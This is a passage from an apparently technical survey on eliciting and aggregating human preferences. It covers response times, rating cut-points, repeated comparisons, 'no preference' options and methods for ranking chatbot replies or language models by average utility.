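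Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani's *Improving Risky-Choice Predictions Using Response Times* reports a similar result for gambles. In two datasets, the response-time method predicted new choices better than standard methods that assume a particular form for utility and noise.

Benkert and colleagues also tested whether response times can correct for the influence of a default answer. In an experiment on COVID-19 vaccination, they asked about 600 people a question with vaccination as the default, no vaccination as the default, or no default. The shares declining the vaccine were 30.3%, 34.2% and 33.5%, respectively. Using only the two groups with defaults, they estimated from response times that 33.8% would decline without a default. This is closer to the observed 33.5% than the 32.3% obtained by averaging the two groups. But with perhaps 200 people in each group, each share has a standard error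 of about three percentage points. Even the difference between the two defaults could be due to chance, so this test is much less informative than the one with snacks.

### Star ratings and unknown cut-points

Star ratings don't avoid the problem of scale, even though users report a number. A user who gives a film four stars has only placed it between two *cut-points*, the levels at which three stars become four and four become five. We don't observe the cut-points, and they may not be evenly spaced.

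Relabeling the rating categories can change which film has the higher average, even if the categories stay in the same order. On a four-star scale, suppose Ann always gives film A three stars, and gives film B one star half the time and four stars the other half. The averages are 3 for A and 2.5 for B. If we relabel the top category as 10 instead of 4, A's average stays at 3 but B's rises to 5.5.

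The value 10 is more extreme than it needs to be. B overtakes A as soon as the top category is worth more than 5, which means that the step from three stars to four is larger than the two steps from one to three combined. That might be true of someone who reserves four stars for the best films of their life. How extreme a relabelling has to be before it reverses a result is clearly important in practice, and it bears on the question in the title of Kaiser and Vendrik (2020), *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?*

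Some comparisons of averages hold under every relabelling. If Ann gives A two or more stars at least as often as she gives B two or more, and the same is true for three or more and for four, then A's average can't be lower than B's, whatever increasing values we attach to the stars. But this does not prove that A has the higher average latent value, because every relabelling gives all four-star ratings the same value. Ann might have liked B far more on some of the occasions she gave it four stars than she ever liked A.

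Bond and Lang (2019), in *The sad truth about happiness scales*, show how serious this problem is for surveys that ask whether people are, for example, very happy, pretty happy or not too happy. These surveys compare groups of people rather than films, but the mathematics is the same. With two possible answers, we can rank the groups' average happiness without further assumptions only if everyone in one group says they are happy and everyone in the other says they are unhappy. With more than two, we can do so only if nobody in the happier group chooses the lowest category and nobody in the other group chooses the highest. Real data hardly ever meet these requirements.

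Researchers usually avoid this problem by assuming that latent happiness follows a normal distribution. Bond and Lang prove that the resulting ranking of averages can still be reversed unless the two groups have exactly the same variance. Suppose the first group has an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1, while the second has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5. Replacing each person's happiness *h* with exp(*h*), and moving the cut-points to match, changes neither the order of people from least to most happy nor their survey answers. But the average of exp(*h*) is exp(average + variance/2), which is 2.7 for the first group and 3.1 for the second, so the second group now has the higher average.

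In their companion paper, *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales: Empirical Results*, Bond and Lang reversed standard results in nine areas of happiness research, including the effects of marriage, children and disability, with transformations they consider plausible. They also tested whether different people turn happiness into answers in the same way, and consistently rejected the idea. This is a serious problem when we compare Ann's ratings with Ben's, but less of a problem when we look only at Ann's, since she may well use the same cut-points for every film.

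### Response times for ratings

*Happy Times* (Liu and Netzer, 2023) proposes using response times here too. Someone who is very happy should say "happy" quickly, while someone close to the cut-point should hesitate. We can then learn how happiness is distributed among people who gave the same answer.

On a film service with thumbs up and thumbs down, their condition for ranking film A at least as high as film B would apply to every time limit. Within each limit, Ann must give A a thumbs up at least as often as she gives B one, and a thumbs down no more often. A's latent value, noise included, is then above any given level at least as often as B's, so A has at least as high an average under every order-preserving change of scale. The cut-point and the link between time and difficulty must be the same for both films, but we don't need to know either.

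The method fails for middle categories. As a film improves from the bottom of the three-star range to the top, it moves away from one cut-point and towards the other, so the rater should answer faster and then slower. A quick three-star rating shows only that the film is well inside the range. A five-star scale has three middle categories, which is why Liu and Netzer suggest that a choice between two answers, with response times, may be more informative than a finer scale.

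An online survey of about 8,000 people tested the idea with seven questions on subjects including happiness, trust and attitudes to risk. Each had a follow-up question that offered a finer choice. For example, people who said they were "rather happy" then chose between "very happy" and "moderately happy". If the link holds, those who chose the stronger answer should have answered the original question faster. On average they did in all 28 comparisons, and 25 of the differences were statistically significant at the 1% level. The researchers adjusted each response time by how long the person took to state their marital status, to allow for people who are quick at everything. This is good evidence that the link exists on average, but the condition requires it to hold over the whole range of response times.

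The condition gave mixed results. In the two-answer version, Liu and Netzer could rank the group averages with high confidence in every comparison on attitudes to risk and on satisfaction with work and social life. They often could not do so for patience, and for overall happiness, trust and politics it depended on which groups they compared. In the three-answer version, they could not rank any groups because the data always violated the requirement for the middle category.

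### When every user has their own scale

Without response times, one could try to correct for each user's habits before comparing ratings, for example by subtracting the user's average rating. This works if users differ only in generosity. But one user's scale may be stretched at the top and another's at the bottom. Wang and Shah point out in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (2018) that there are often too few ratings to estimate such differences. They quote John Langford, programme chair of a large machine-learning conference in 2012, who tried to normalise reviewers' scores and found it "significantly harmful".

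Wang and Shah prove that a person's ratings can be useful beyond their order, contrary to what many researchers have concluded. In their example, two reviewers each score one of two items, chosen at random. A reviewer's scores rise with the item's true value but are otherwise arbitrary. Neither reviewer scores both items, so a method that uses only the order of each reviewer's ratings can only guess which item is better.

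Suppose a lenient reviewer would give the better item 0.9 and the worse one 0.7, while a strict reviewer would give them 0.3 and 0.1. If the lenient reviewer gets the better item and the strict reviewer gets the worse one, the scores are 0.9 and 0.1, so the better item gets the higher score. If they swap items, the better item gets 0.3 and the worse one gets 0.7. Always trusting the higher score is right half the time, the same as guessing. But the gap between the scores is 0.8 when the higher score is right and only 0.4 when it is wrong. Wang and Shah show that the gap is always larger when the higher score is right, whatever scales the reviewers use.

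They exploit this by trusting the higher score with a probability that increases with the gap. One of their suggestions is

probability = ½ × (1 + gap/(1 + gap)).

In the example, this gives 72% for a gap of 0.8 and 64% for a gap of 0.4. The method is then right 72% of the time under one assignment and 36% under the other, or 54% on average. It beats guessing for every possible pair of scales.

The randomness is essential because no fixed rule beats guessing in every case, as Wang and Shah prove. A fixed rule might choose the higher score if the gap is more than 0.5 and the lower score otherwise. That rule would be right every time in this example, but only half the time if both gaps were above 0.5 or both were below it.

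The advantage can be very small, since the difference between the two gaps has no lower limit. It also depends on assigning the items at random. Users of a film service choose what to watch, so lenient users may watch different films from strict users, and the proof no longer applies.

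## Can noise be told apart from real disagreement between users?

Comparisons avoid the problem of personal rating scales, but a service that pools many users' comparisons still has to work out why they disagree. Suppose again that 60% of answers favour A over B. The two populations from the earlier example could produce this result, and so could a third:

- Uniformly leaning: everyone picks A with probability 0.6.
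- Firmly split: 60% of people always pick A and 40% always pick B.
- Mostly undecided: everyone has no preference 80% of the time and tosses a coin because the form requires an answer. The other 20% of the time, they prefer A and pick it.

The third population also picks A 60% of the time (half of 80%, plus 20%), so all three are observationally equivalent under pooled data.

### What pooled answers leave open

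Saravanan and colleagues describe any such population with three numbers. Count a preference for A as +1, a preference for B as −1 and no preference as 0, and let *m* be one person's average over many occasions. Then:

- the average direction, *μ*, is the mean of *m* across people
- persistent disagreement, *τ*, is the variance of *m* across people
- the share of non-answers, *α*, is how often people have no preference, averaged across people.

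Fair coin tosses average zero, so they don't change *m*. The pooled share for A is (1 + *μ*)/2, so a 60–40 result implies a *μ* of 0.2. In the firmly split population, *m* is +1 for 60% of people and −1 for the rest, so *τ* is 1 − 0.2², or 0.96. In the other two populations everyone has the same *m*, so *τ* is 0.

Saravanan and colleagues prove that pooled answers determine *μ*, and that they leave open every combination of non-negative *α* and *τ* for which

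*α* ≤ 1 − |*μ*| and *τ* ≤ 1 − *α* − *μ*².

With a 60–40 result, *α* can be anything from 0 to 0.8, and *τ* can be anything from 0 to 0.96 − *α*.

The limits arise because a person's |*m*| is at most 1 minus their share of non-answers. For example, someone who has no preference half the time can't have an *m* above 0.5 or below −0.5. Averaging this over people gives the first limit. For the second, *m*² is never larger than |*m*|, so the average of *m*² is at most 1 − *α*, and subtracting *μ*² gives the limit on the variance.

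The proof that every value of *τ* within these limits is possible uses two populations with the same *μ* and *α*. In one, everyone is alike, so *τ* is 0. In the other, everyone is perfectly consistent, which gives the maximum *τ*. If *α* is 0.5, for example, 35% always prefer A, 15% always prefer B and 50% never have a preference, so *τ* is 0.46. Mixing the two populations in different proportions produces every value in between.

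Pooled answers narrow down *τ* least when they are evenly split. At 50–50, *τ* could be as high as 1, while at 90–10 it is at most 0.36.

Assuming that undecided people choose between two options as if tossing a fair coin can make pooled data look more reliable than it is. Suppose 20% of people prefer A, 40% prefer B, and 40% have no preference but click the first option, which is always A. A then wins 60–40, although most people with a preference favour B. Showing the options in random order would split the undecided clicks evenly, but it wouldn't help if undecided people picked the longer reply.

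### What pooled answers do reveal

Pooled answers do determine how often each option wins against each other option people compare it with. Pukdee and colleagues call these win shares the *conditional preference distribution* and treat them as the target of preference learning, whatever process produced the answers. The Bradley–Terry model can represent the win shares only if the odds of A beating C equal the odds of A beating B times the odds of B beating C. Pukdee and colleagues show that the model can represent them exactly when drawing winners from one distribution and losers, independently, from another could reproduce them. An option's utility is then the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency among winners to its frequency among losers.

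Persistent disagreement can break this condition even if every user satisfies it. Suppose half the users pick A over B and B over C at odds of 9 to 1, and therefore A over C at 81 to 1, while the other half always choose at random. In the pooled data, A beats B and B beats C 70% of the time each. The Bradley–Terry model would predict that A beats C 84% of the time, but the actual rate is 74%.

A company that fits the Bradley–Terry model to such data will get the closest approximation the model allows, with more weight on the pairs that people compare most often. Pukdee and colleagues checked this on artificial data. With 131,072 comparisons, the predicted win probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points when the model was correct and 6.6 points when it was not. More data would not remove all of the 6.6-point error.

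If we assume that every user follows the Bradley–Terry model, the misfit in the A, B and C example shows disagreement in the pooled data, because the 74% rules out a population of identical users. Without that assumption, identical users who each pick A over C 74% of the time would fit just as well. The example is therefore consistent with the theorem of Saravanan and colleagues, who make no assumption about how a person's answers to different questions are related.

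### Asking the same person twice

Suppose the service asks some people about A and B twice, and their answers are independent given their latent preferences. If we code the answers as +1 and −1, the average product of one person's two answers is *m* × *m*, or *m*². Across people, the average of *m*² is *μ*² + *τ*. Subtracting *μ*² gives the covariance between first and second answers, so

covariance of a person's two answers = *τ*.

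We can also express this in terms of disagreement. The product of two answers is +1 if they agree and −1 if they differ, so the probability that they differ is (1 − average product)/2. That gives

probability that two strangers disagree = (1 − *μ*²)/2,

probability that a person disagrees with themselves = (1 − *μ*² − *τ*)/2.

The probability that two strangers disagree exceeds the probability that a person disagrees with themselves by *τ*/2. With a 60–40 result, two strangers disagree with probability 0.48 in every population. In the uniformly leaning population, people disagree with themselves just as often, so *τ* is 0. In the firmly split population, people never disagree with themselves, so the gap is 0.48 and *τ* is 0.96.

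The standard deviation of people's win probabilities is √*τ*/2. If *τ* is 0.04, for example, they typically differ from the average by about 10 percentage points. Two answers per person are enough to estimate this spread, but not to establish each person's win probability.

### Allowing "no preference"

Asking the same people repeatedly can't distinguish the uniformly leaning population from the mostly undecided one, because in both, everyone has a 60% chance of picking A each time, regardless of their earlier answers.

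A "no preference" button would distinguish the uniformly leaning population from the mostly undecided one. Nobody in the uniformly leaning population would press it, while people in the mostly undecided population would press it 80% of the time. Repeated answers would still be needed to distinguish the uniformly leaning population from the firmly split one, because nobody in either would press the button.

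| | Uniformly leaning | Firmly split | Mostly undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers for A when forced to choose | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Two strangers disagree | 48% | 48% | 48% |
| A person disagrees with themselves | 48% | 0% | 48% |
| "No preference", when offered | 0% | 0% | 80% |

Saravanan and colleagues prove that repeated answers and the button together determine all three numbers, but neither does alone. They also show that one button measures only the total share of non-answers. The service would need separate buttons to distinguish people who like both options equally from people who find them impossible to compare.

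Offering the button twice shows whether the same people press it each time. If 80% of people press it the first time, that could mean that everyone lacks a preference 80% of the time, or that 80% of people never have one. If presses are independent given a person's latent preference, 64% of people would press it both times in the first case and 80% in the second.

The method relies on people using the button in the same way, but they may not do so. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgments, individual annotators called between 0% and 25.7% of comparisons ties, and those who called more ties tended to agree less with the consensus. Some of them may have had weak preferences that other people would have reported. If so, *α* partly measures how readily people press the button.

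When a dataset has no such button, researchers sometimes judge from the content whether people had a preference. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases where an annotator had given the same chatbot exchange scores at least 15 points apart. One annotator scored an exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers decided that people had no real preference in 25 of the 44 cases, because the content gave them no plausible basis for one. That seems right for a greeting, but the decision depends on the researchers' reading of the content. The scores could also have come from people with mild preferences and a lot of response noise.

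### A rule for acting on disagreement

Saravanan and colleagues turn these quantities into a rule, with one threshold for *α* and one for *τ*:

1. If *α* is above its threshold, ask again in a way that allows richer answers, or hold off.
2. Otherwise, if *τ* is above its threshold, personalise.
3. Otherwise, treat the variation as noise and average it away, which they call denoising.

They check *α* first because they consider it safer to get better answers before acting on the ones in hand.

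They also calculate how many answers are enough. Let *Q* be the number of questions, *g* the smallest distance between any true value of *α* or *τ* and its threshold, and *δ* the acceptable probability of making any wrong decision. For each question, it is enough to have

- (128/*g*²) × ln(6*Q*/*δ*) single forced choices
- (32/*g*²) × ln(6*Q*/*δ*) repeated pairs
- (2/*g*²) × ln(6*Q*/*δ*) answers with a "no preference" button.

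For one question, a distance of 0.1 and a 5% risk of error, this comes to about 61,000 single choices, 15,000 repeated pairs and 960 answers with the button.

Far less data would usually be enough. The proof requires errors smaller than half the distance to the threshold, although any error smaller than the full distance would leave the decision unchanged. This alone makes the required sample sizes four times larger than necessary. With plenty of single choices and *n* repeated pairs, the standard error of *τ* is at most about 1/√*n*, so 400 repeated pairs will usually put the estimate within 0.1 of the true value.

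In their simulation, there were 360 questions, 120 for each action, and both thresholds were 0.15:

| Correct action | *τ* | *α* |
|---|---|---|
| Denoise | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Personalise | 0.35 | 0.02 |
| Ask again | 0.02 | 0.35 |

The three groups of questions had identical win shares. Each question received 512 single choices, between 2 and 64 repeated pairs, and the same number of answers with the button. Saravanan and colleagues report that only repeats and the button together reliably recovered all three actions (denoising, personalising and asking again). Their rules partly guaranteed this result, because the rule without the button never chose to ask again and the rule without repeats never chose to personalise, so neither could be right more than two-thirds of the time. For pooled choices alone, they chose denoising every time, which is right for a third of the questions by design.

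Even with 64 repeated pairs, the standard error of *τ* is about 0.12, so we expect the full rule to personalise wrongly on about 15% of the questions where it should denoise.

All the data in the paper are synthetic. The simulated people answer independently each time and choose either option with equal probability when undecided, as the theorems assume. The simulation checks the mathematics but provides no evidence about how real people behave.

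### When repeated answers are not independent

Memory makes people look more firmly divided than they are. If a share *r* of people repeat their first answer from memory, whatever their preference, the estimate becomes

*τ* + *r* × (1 − *μ*² − *τ*).

In the uniformly leaning population, the estimate is 0.96*r*, where *r* is the share of people who answer from memory. If half of them do, the estimate is 0.48, although the true value is 0. With a threshold of 0.15, the service starts personalising for users who are all alike when only about 16% of them answer from memory.

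Changes of taste have the opposite effect. If 10% of people in the firmly split population change sides between sessions, in equal numbers each way, the estimate of *τ* falls from 0.96 to 0.76. The lower figure may be more useful for measuring how much disagreement lasts from one session to the next, but calling the remaining variation response noise would be wrong.

With two answers per person, the service often can't detect such problems. If the win shares are the same in both sessions, and people disagree with themselves no more often than with strangers, some population with independent answers will always fit the data. But if people disagree with themselves more often than with strangers, the estimate of *τ* is negative, which is impossible for a variance and reveals that something is wrong. This happens, for example, if everyone always picks the reply on the left and the replies swap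 sides between sessions, because everyone then contradicts themselves.

### Self-disagreement in real data

To estimate *τ*, a study needs answers from the same person twice and from different people, all to the same questions. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, each participant judged replies to their own queries, so the 68% retest agreement can't be compared with agreement between different people.

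In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) collected both kinds of answer. They asked 16 people to label 50 texts in each of four tasks, and to label them again two weeks later. The tasks were to judge whether a text was offensive, what sentiment it expressed, whether one sentence followed from another (entailment), and whether an expression referred to anything (anaphora). These are labels rather than preferences, but the same arithmetic applies. For the tasks with three possible labels, the gap is the sum of the variances in people's probabilities of choosing each label.

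The last column below shows the gap as a percentage of the disagreement between two people. It would be 0% in the uniformly leaning population and 100% in the firmly split one.

| Task | Two people disagree | A person disagrees with themselves | Persistent share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 31.7% | 25.6% | 19% |
| Sentiment | 36.4% | 30.8% | 15% |
| Entailment | 41.4% | 27.4% | 34% |
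| Anaphora | 23.8% | 19.5% | 18% |
| Overall | 33.3% | 25.8% | 23% |

If repeated answers were independent and opinions didn't change, less than a quarter of the disagreement between people was persistent. The true share is lower if people remembered their earlier answers, and higher if they changed their minds during the two weeks. The researchers chose texts that had divided earlier annotators, so the result may not hold for ordinary texts. With only 16 people and 50 texts per task, the differences between tasks could be largely due to chance. Still, there is no sign that the offence and sentiment tasks, usually considered subjective, produced more persistent disagreement than the two linguistic tasks.

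Abercrombie and colleagues hoped to use the two measures to sort texts by the cause of disagreement. If people disagree with each other but not with themselves, the text is presumably a matter of opinion. If they also disagree with themselves, it may be ambiguous. Two researchers labelled each text subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, but these labels did not predict either kind of agreement. This is weak evidence against the idea, because the two researchers often disagreed about the labels. On anaphora, they agreed barely more often than they would have by chance.

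Few other datasets allow the calculation. Abercrombie and colleagues searched more than 80,000 computational linguistics papers and found only 56 that reported how often annotators agreed with themselves. In most of those, annotators repeated the task in the same session, when they were likely to remember their earlier answers best. In two studies that varied the time between repeats, annotators were less consistent after longer gaps.

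When repeated answers aren't available, some researchers use annotators' backgrounds. *NUTMEG* (2025) presents a method that estimates how reliable each annotator is and infers a separate label for each demographic group. This can work well if the disagreement is between groups. But if every group has the same 60–40 split, every group will get the same label, and the method could mistake a consistent minority for unreliable annotators.

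Separating noise from stable opinion also changes how to judge a system's accuracy. According to *How Accurate Does It Feel?* (2023), *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues) proposes scoring classifiers against each annotator's stable opinion instead of a single label for everyone. If we take a person's stable opinion to be the answer they give most often, a classifier that always predicts A would be wrong for 40% of people in the firmly split population and right for everyone in the uniformly leaning one.

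## How many repeated answers per user are needed?

Two answers per person are enough to estimate persistent disagreement, because the covariance between the two answers equals *τ*. But *τ* doesn't determine which option a service should choose if it has to show everyone the same one. One reasonable choice is the option with the highest average utility across users. A majority vote can fail to select this option when a minority feels much more strongly than the majority.

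### What *d* answers reveal

Suppose each person answers the same question *d* times, independently, picking A with their own win probability *p* each time. The chance that a person picks A exactly *w* times is

C(*d*, *w*) × *p*^*w* × (1 − *p*)^(*d* − *w*),

where C(*d*, *w*) is the number of ways to choose *w* answers out of *d*. Multiplied out, this is a polynomial in *p* with no power higher than *d*. With two answers, for example, the chances of picking A twice, once and never are *p*², 2*p* − 2*p*² and 1 − 2*p* + *p*².

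We don't know anyone's *p*, so we observe only the average of these chances across people. This average depends only on the averages of *p*, *p*² and so on up to *p*^*d*, which are the first *d* *moments* of the distribution of win probabilities. Two populations with the same first *d* moments therefore can't be told apart, however many people we ask.

The answers determine all *d* moments. Tian, Kong and Valiant (2017) estimate them in *Learning Populations of Parameters*, using the fact that *p*^*k* is the chance of picking A *k* times in a row. If someone picks A in three out of four answers, three of the six pairs of their answers are both A, so that person contributes 1/2 to the estimate of the average *p*².

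Knowing more moments narrows down the full distribution only slowly. Tian and colleagues measure error as the average distance people's win probabilities would have to move to turn the estimated distribution into the true one. With ten answers per person, no method can guarantee an error below 2.5 percentage points, even with unlimited people. With *d* answers per person, their method has an error of order 1/*d* if there are enough people, while using each person's share of A answers gives an error of order 1/√*d*.

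### Two populations with opposite average utilities

To connect win probabilities with average utility, let utilities run from 0 to 1 and replace the noise spread *s* in the Bradley–Terry model with its inverse, the *sensitivity* *β*. A person's utility difference is then ln(*p*/(1 − *p*))/*β*. Suppose *β* is 5 for everyone, and consider two populations:

- Uniform: everyone has a win probability of 0.55.
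- Lopsided: 15.6% of people have a win probability of 0.01, and 84.4% have 0.65.

In the lopsided population, the minority prefers B by 0.92 and the majority prefers A by only 0.12, so B has the higher average utility.

| | Uniform | Lopsided |
|---|---|---|
| Picks A when asked once | 55% | 55% |
| Average utility of A minus that of B | +0.04 | −0.04 |
| Picks A both times | 30% | 36% |
| Picks each option once | 50% | 39% |
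| Picks B both times | 20% | 26% |

It takes two answers per person to distinguish the two populations. With 200 people, the 11-percentage-point gap in the middle row of the two-answer results is about three standard errors.

This depends on each user's answers being independent. If 22% of the uniform population repeated their first answer from memory, that population's pairs of answers would look the same as the lopsided population's. We would then conclude that B has the higher average utility when A actually does.

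It also depends on everyone having the same *β*. Suppose the minority's answers are half as noisy as everyone else's. A win probability of 0.01 then implies a utility difference of 0.46 instead of 0.92, and A comes out ahead by 0.03. More repeats wouldn't reveal this difference in noise.

Two answers per user are not always enough, even when both assumptions hold. Suppose that in one population, 20% of people pick A with probability 0.1 and 80% pick it with probability 0.6. In a second population, 20% pick A with probability 0.9 and 80% pick it with probability 0.4. In both populations, 29% of people pick A twice, 29% pick B twice and 42% pick each once. Yet average utility is higher for B in the first population and for A in the second. A third answer distinguishes the two populations, since 17.3% of people pick A three times in the first and 19.7% do in the second.

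### What single comparisons cost

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) calculates how much average utility a service can lose by asking each user for only one comparison. In a version of its example with *β* = 5, about 20% of people have a utility of 1 for A and 0 for everything else. The other 80% have a utility of 0 for A and 0.1 for everything else. Every option then wins half its comparisons against every other, so the data don't distinguish A from the other options, even though A's average utility is 0.20 and every other option's is 0.08.

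With many options, a service that has to guess will probably miss A. Gölz and colleagues prove that no method using one comparison per user can guarantee more than a fraction

(2/*β*) × (1 − exp(−*β*)) / (1 + exp(−*β*))

of the best possible average utility when the number of options is large. For *β* = 5, that is about 39%. One existing method, Nash learning from human feedback, achieves this guarantee. It picks a mixture of options that no other mixture beats in more than half of comparisons.

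The standard way of training language models on comparisons fits one Bradley–Terry model to everyone's answers. With enough data, this model ranks options by *Borda count*, which is an option's average win share against the alternatives in the dataset. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) explains this, building on a result by Siththaranjan and colleagues.

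Borda count can favour an option that few people like much. In one of Shirali and colleagues' examples, a third of users give long summaries a utility of 4, medium ones 1 and short ones 0. Another third give short summaries 4, medium ones 1 and long ones 0. The rest give medium summaries 1 and the others 0. Long and short summaries both have an average utility of 1.33, compared with 1 for medium. But with *β* = 1, medium summaries beat each of the others in 50.3% of comparisons, so they have the highest Borda count.

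Unlike average utility, Borda count also depends on which alternatives people compare. Using preferences estimated from 1,519 questions in Pew Research Center surveys, Shirali and colleagues found that changing the mix of alternatives could change the ranking for 306 questions and the top answer for 136.

### How many repeats are enough for average utility?

Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, consider how to rank language models by average utility. They draw *contexts*, each consisting of one user and one task, and collect *d* independent comparisons of the same two models in each. Utilities lie between 0 and 1 and can otherwise vary freely between users and tasks, while *β* is known and the same for everyone. They ask how large *d* must be for some finite number of contexts to give the right ranking with high probability,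 when the smallest gap in average utility between any two models is *ε*.

**Naive averaging** estimates the utility difference in each context and averages the estimates. Because true differences can't exceed 1, it reduces any estimate above 1 to 1. If the true difference is 1, this corrects the overestimates but not the underestimates, so the average is too low by an amount of order 1/√*d*. When the true difference is well inside the limits, the error is only of order 1/*d*.

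Suppose slightly more than a third of users prefer A by 1 and the rest prefer B by 0.5. A has a slightly higher average utility, but underestimating how strongly A's supporters prefer it can put B ahead in the estimate. To avoid this, the method needs at least on the order of 1/*ε*² repeated answers per user. Adding more contexts doesn't help, because it only makes the estimate of the wrong average more precise.

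**The harmonic score** avoids most of this error by using the identity

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = (*p* − (1 − *p*)) + (*p*² − (1 − *p*)²)/2 + (*p*³ − (1 − *p*)³)/3 + …

The first *d* terms involve only the first *d* moments, so *d* answers can estimate them without bias. If a person picks A *w* times, the score is

(H(*w*) − H(*d* − *w*))/*β*,

where H(*w*) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*w* and H(0) = 0. With *β* = 1, someone who picks A three times out of three scores 1.83, and someone who picks it twice out of three scores 0.5. The missing terms shrink roughly geometrically as *d* grows, so the method needs only on the order of log(1/*ε*) repeats.

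Aiyer and Shao also correct the naive method directly, replacing each cut-off estimate with a value from a lookup table designed to keep the average error small. This also needs on the order of log(1/*ε*) repeats, but some table values can be large, so their guarantee requires more contexts.

Despite the logarithm, the sufficient number of repeats depends strongly on *β*. For a gap of 0.01, Aiyer and Shao's sufficient condition for the harmonic score gives 28 repeats when *β* is 1 and about 1,600 when *β* is 5. Fewer may be enough in practice, but the score can still need many. In the lopsided population, it wrongly puts A ahead until each person has given 19 answers, although two answers are enough to distinguish that population from the uniform one. The score needs many answers to reflect how strongly the minority prefers B.

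**Random stopping** reduces the average number of questions. The method draws the number of questions for each context at random, with large numbers much less likely than small ones. For each *k* up to that number, it adds a positive term if the first *k* answers are all A, a negative term if they are all B, and nothing otherwise. It gives later terms extra weight to make up for how rarely it reaches them.

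The average number of questions per context then stays below a fixed limit, however small *ε* is. With the settings in Aiyer and Shao's experiments, the limit is about 2.3 when *β* is 1, and the same rule gives just under six when *β* is 5. A few contexts still need long sequences of questions, up to order log(1/*ε*), so the service must be able to ask some people the same question many times.

### Why fewer repeats are not enough

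Aiyer and Shao prove that no method can improve on log(1/*ε*) answers per person in the worst case. With *d* answers per person, we can recover the average of any polynomial in *p* of degree *d* or less. Average utility is the average of ln(*p*/(1 − *p*))/*β*, which isn't a polynomial, so we can recover it only as accurately as a polynomial of degree *d* can approximate that function. For any *d*, Aiyer and Shao construct two mirror-image populations that have the same first *d* moments but opposite average utility differences, each with a magnitude at least as large as the error of the best approximation.

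They show that this error is at least

2*r*^*k*/(*βk*), with *r* = tanh(*β*/4),

where *k* is the smallest odd number greater than *d*. When *β* is 5, a gap of 0.01 therefore requires at least nine repeats, and a gap of 0.001 at least 17. Making the gap ten times smaller adds only eight repeats to this minimum. Moving from one answer to two doesn't improve the worst case at all, which fits the earlier mirror-image example.

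### Tests on simulated comparisons

Aiyer and Shao tested the methods on five simulated models with *β* = 1. In the most varied population, users strongly disagreed about two of the models. The table shows the smallest number of repeats they tried at which each method's expected scores gave the right ranking. For random stopping, it shows the average number of questions per context.

| Smallest gap | Naive averaging | Lookup table | Harmonic score | Random stopping |
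|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1 | 12 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 0.015 | 512 | 12 | 4 | 1.8 |
| 0.005 | 4,096 | 16 | 8 | 2.1 |
| 0.002 | 24,576 | 16 | 12 | 2.2 |

Naive averaging needs one comparison per context when the gap between the two models is 0.02 but 512 when it is 0.015, because single comparisons favour the better model at the larger gap and the worse one at the smaller gap. In less varied populations, one comparison per context was enough even at a gap of 0.015.

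For a more realistic test, they used about 140,000 votes from LM Arena, a site where users compare chatbot replies. They sorted the prompts into 30 groups, estimated how five models performed in each, and set the average utilities 0.005 apart. With the groups in their original proportions, one comparison per context gave the right ranking. Naive averaging failed only when the researchers shifted the proportions most of the way toward a mix chosen to make it fail. It then needed 96 repeats, while the harmonic score needed four.

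This is weak evidence that LM Arena's ranking needs repeated votes. But each group combined many users, so the simulation may have removed some of the disagreement that would make them necessary.

The number of contexts may be a bigger obstacle. With up to 32 repeats and the misleading mix of prompts, the harmonic score gave the right ranking in 60% of simulations with 100,000 contexts, using 3.2 million answers. Random stopping got it right in 64% of simulations with a million contexts, using about 2.3 million answers. By comparison, Aiyer and Shao cite an LM Arena dataset from January 2024 with 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each.

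### Assuming symmetry instead of repeating questions

*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) ranks options by average utility from single comparisons by assuming that people's utilities are distributed symmetrically around the average. This means that if some people like option A more than average by a certain amount, equally many like it less than average by the same amount. Under this assumption, the option that wins most comparisons also has the higher average utility.

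To see why, suppose A and B have the same average utility. By symmetry, for every person who prefers A by some amount, another prefers B by the same amount, so A wins half the comparisons. Raising everyone's utility for A increases its win share, so A wins more than half whenever its average utility is higher.

The sign estimator therefore chooses utilities that agree with as many answers as possible, regardless of how large each majority is. The standard method fits the win shares themselves. Under an assumption about how the compared options vary, Aouad and colleagues show that the standard method weights each user by their average *p*(1 − *p*). A user whose win probabilities are all near 50% gets a weight of 0.25, while one whose win probabilities are all near 1% or 99% gets about 0.01, so users with the strongest preferences count least.

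The guarantee applies to utilities that are weighted sums of an option's features. The error in the estimated weights, apart from their overall scale, is roughly inversely proportional to the cube root of the number of comparisons, so halving the error takes about eight times as many comparisons.

The test of the sign estimator used 200 simulated users, created by giving a language model real people's survey answers. With 200,000 comparisons of chatbot replies, the sign estimator's result differed from the true average preference on about 8% of pairs, compared with 12–13% for the standard method. The simulated preferences were not made symmetric, so the method can tolerate some asymmetry. But two simulated users' win probabilities differed by only 10 percentage points on average. The test is therefore weak evidence about populations with a small minority who feel very strongly, such as the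 lopsided one, where the sign estimator would wrongly choose A.

One answer per person can't show whether the symmetry assumption holds for a given pair, but three answers per person can sometimes show that it fails. If a question splits 50–50, symmetry implies that the share of people who pick A all three times equals the share who pick B all three times. In the population where 20% of people have a 0.1 probability of picking A and 80% have a 0.6 probability, 17.3% pick A every time and 19.7% pick B every time. It would take about 2,600 people to make that gap twice its standard error.

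### When there are only a few preference types

Another way to limit the number of repeats is to assume that the population consists of *K* preference types, with everyone in a type having the same win probability. We then have 2*K* − 1 unknowns, made up of *K* win probabilities and *K* − 1 population shares, since the shares add up to 100%. Because *d* answers per person provide *d* moments, 2*K* − 1 answers per person seem to be the minimum.

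Vandermeulen and Scott (2015), in *On The Identifiability of Mixture Models from Grouped Samples*, prove that this number is always enough and that 2*K* − 2 sometimes isn't. For two types, we can do the calculation by hand. Call the moments *m*₁, *m*₂ and *m*₃. The two win probabilities are the solutions of *p*² = *ap* + *b*, where

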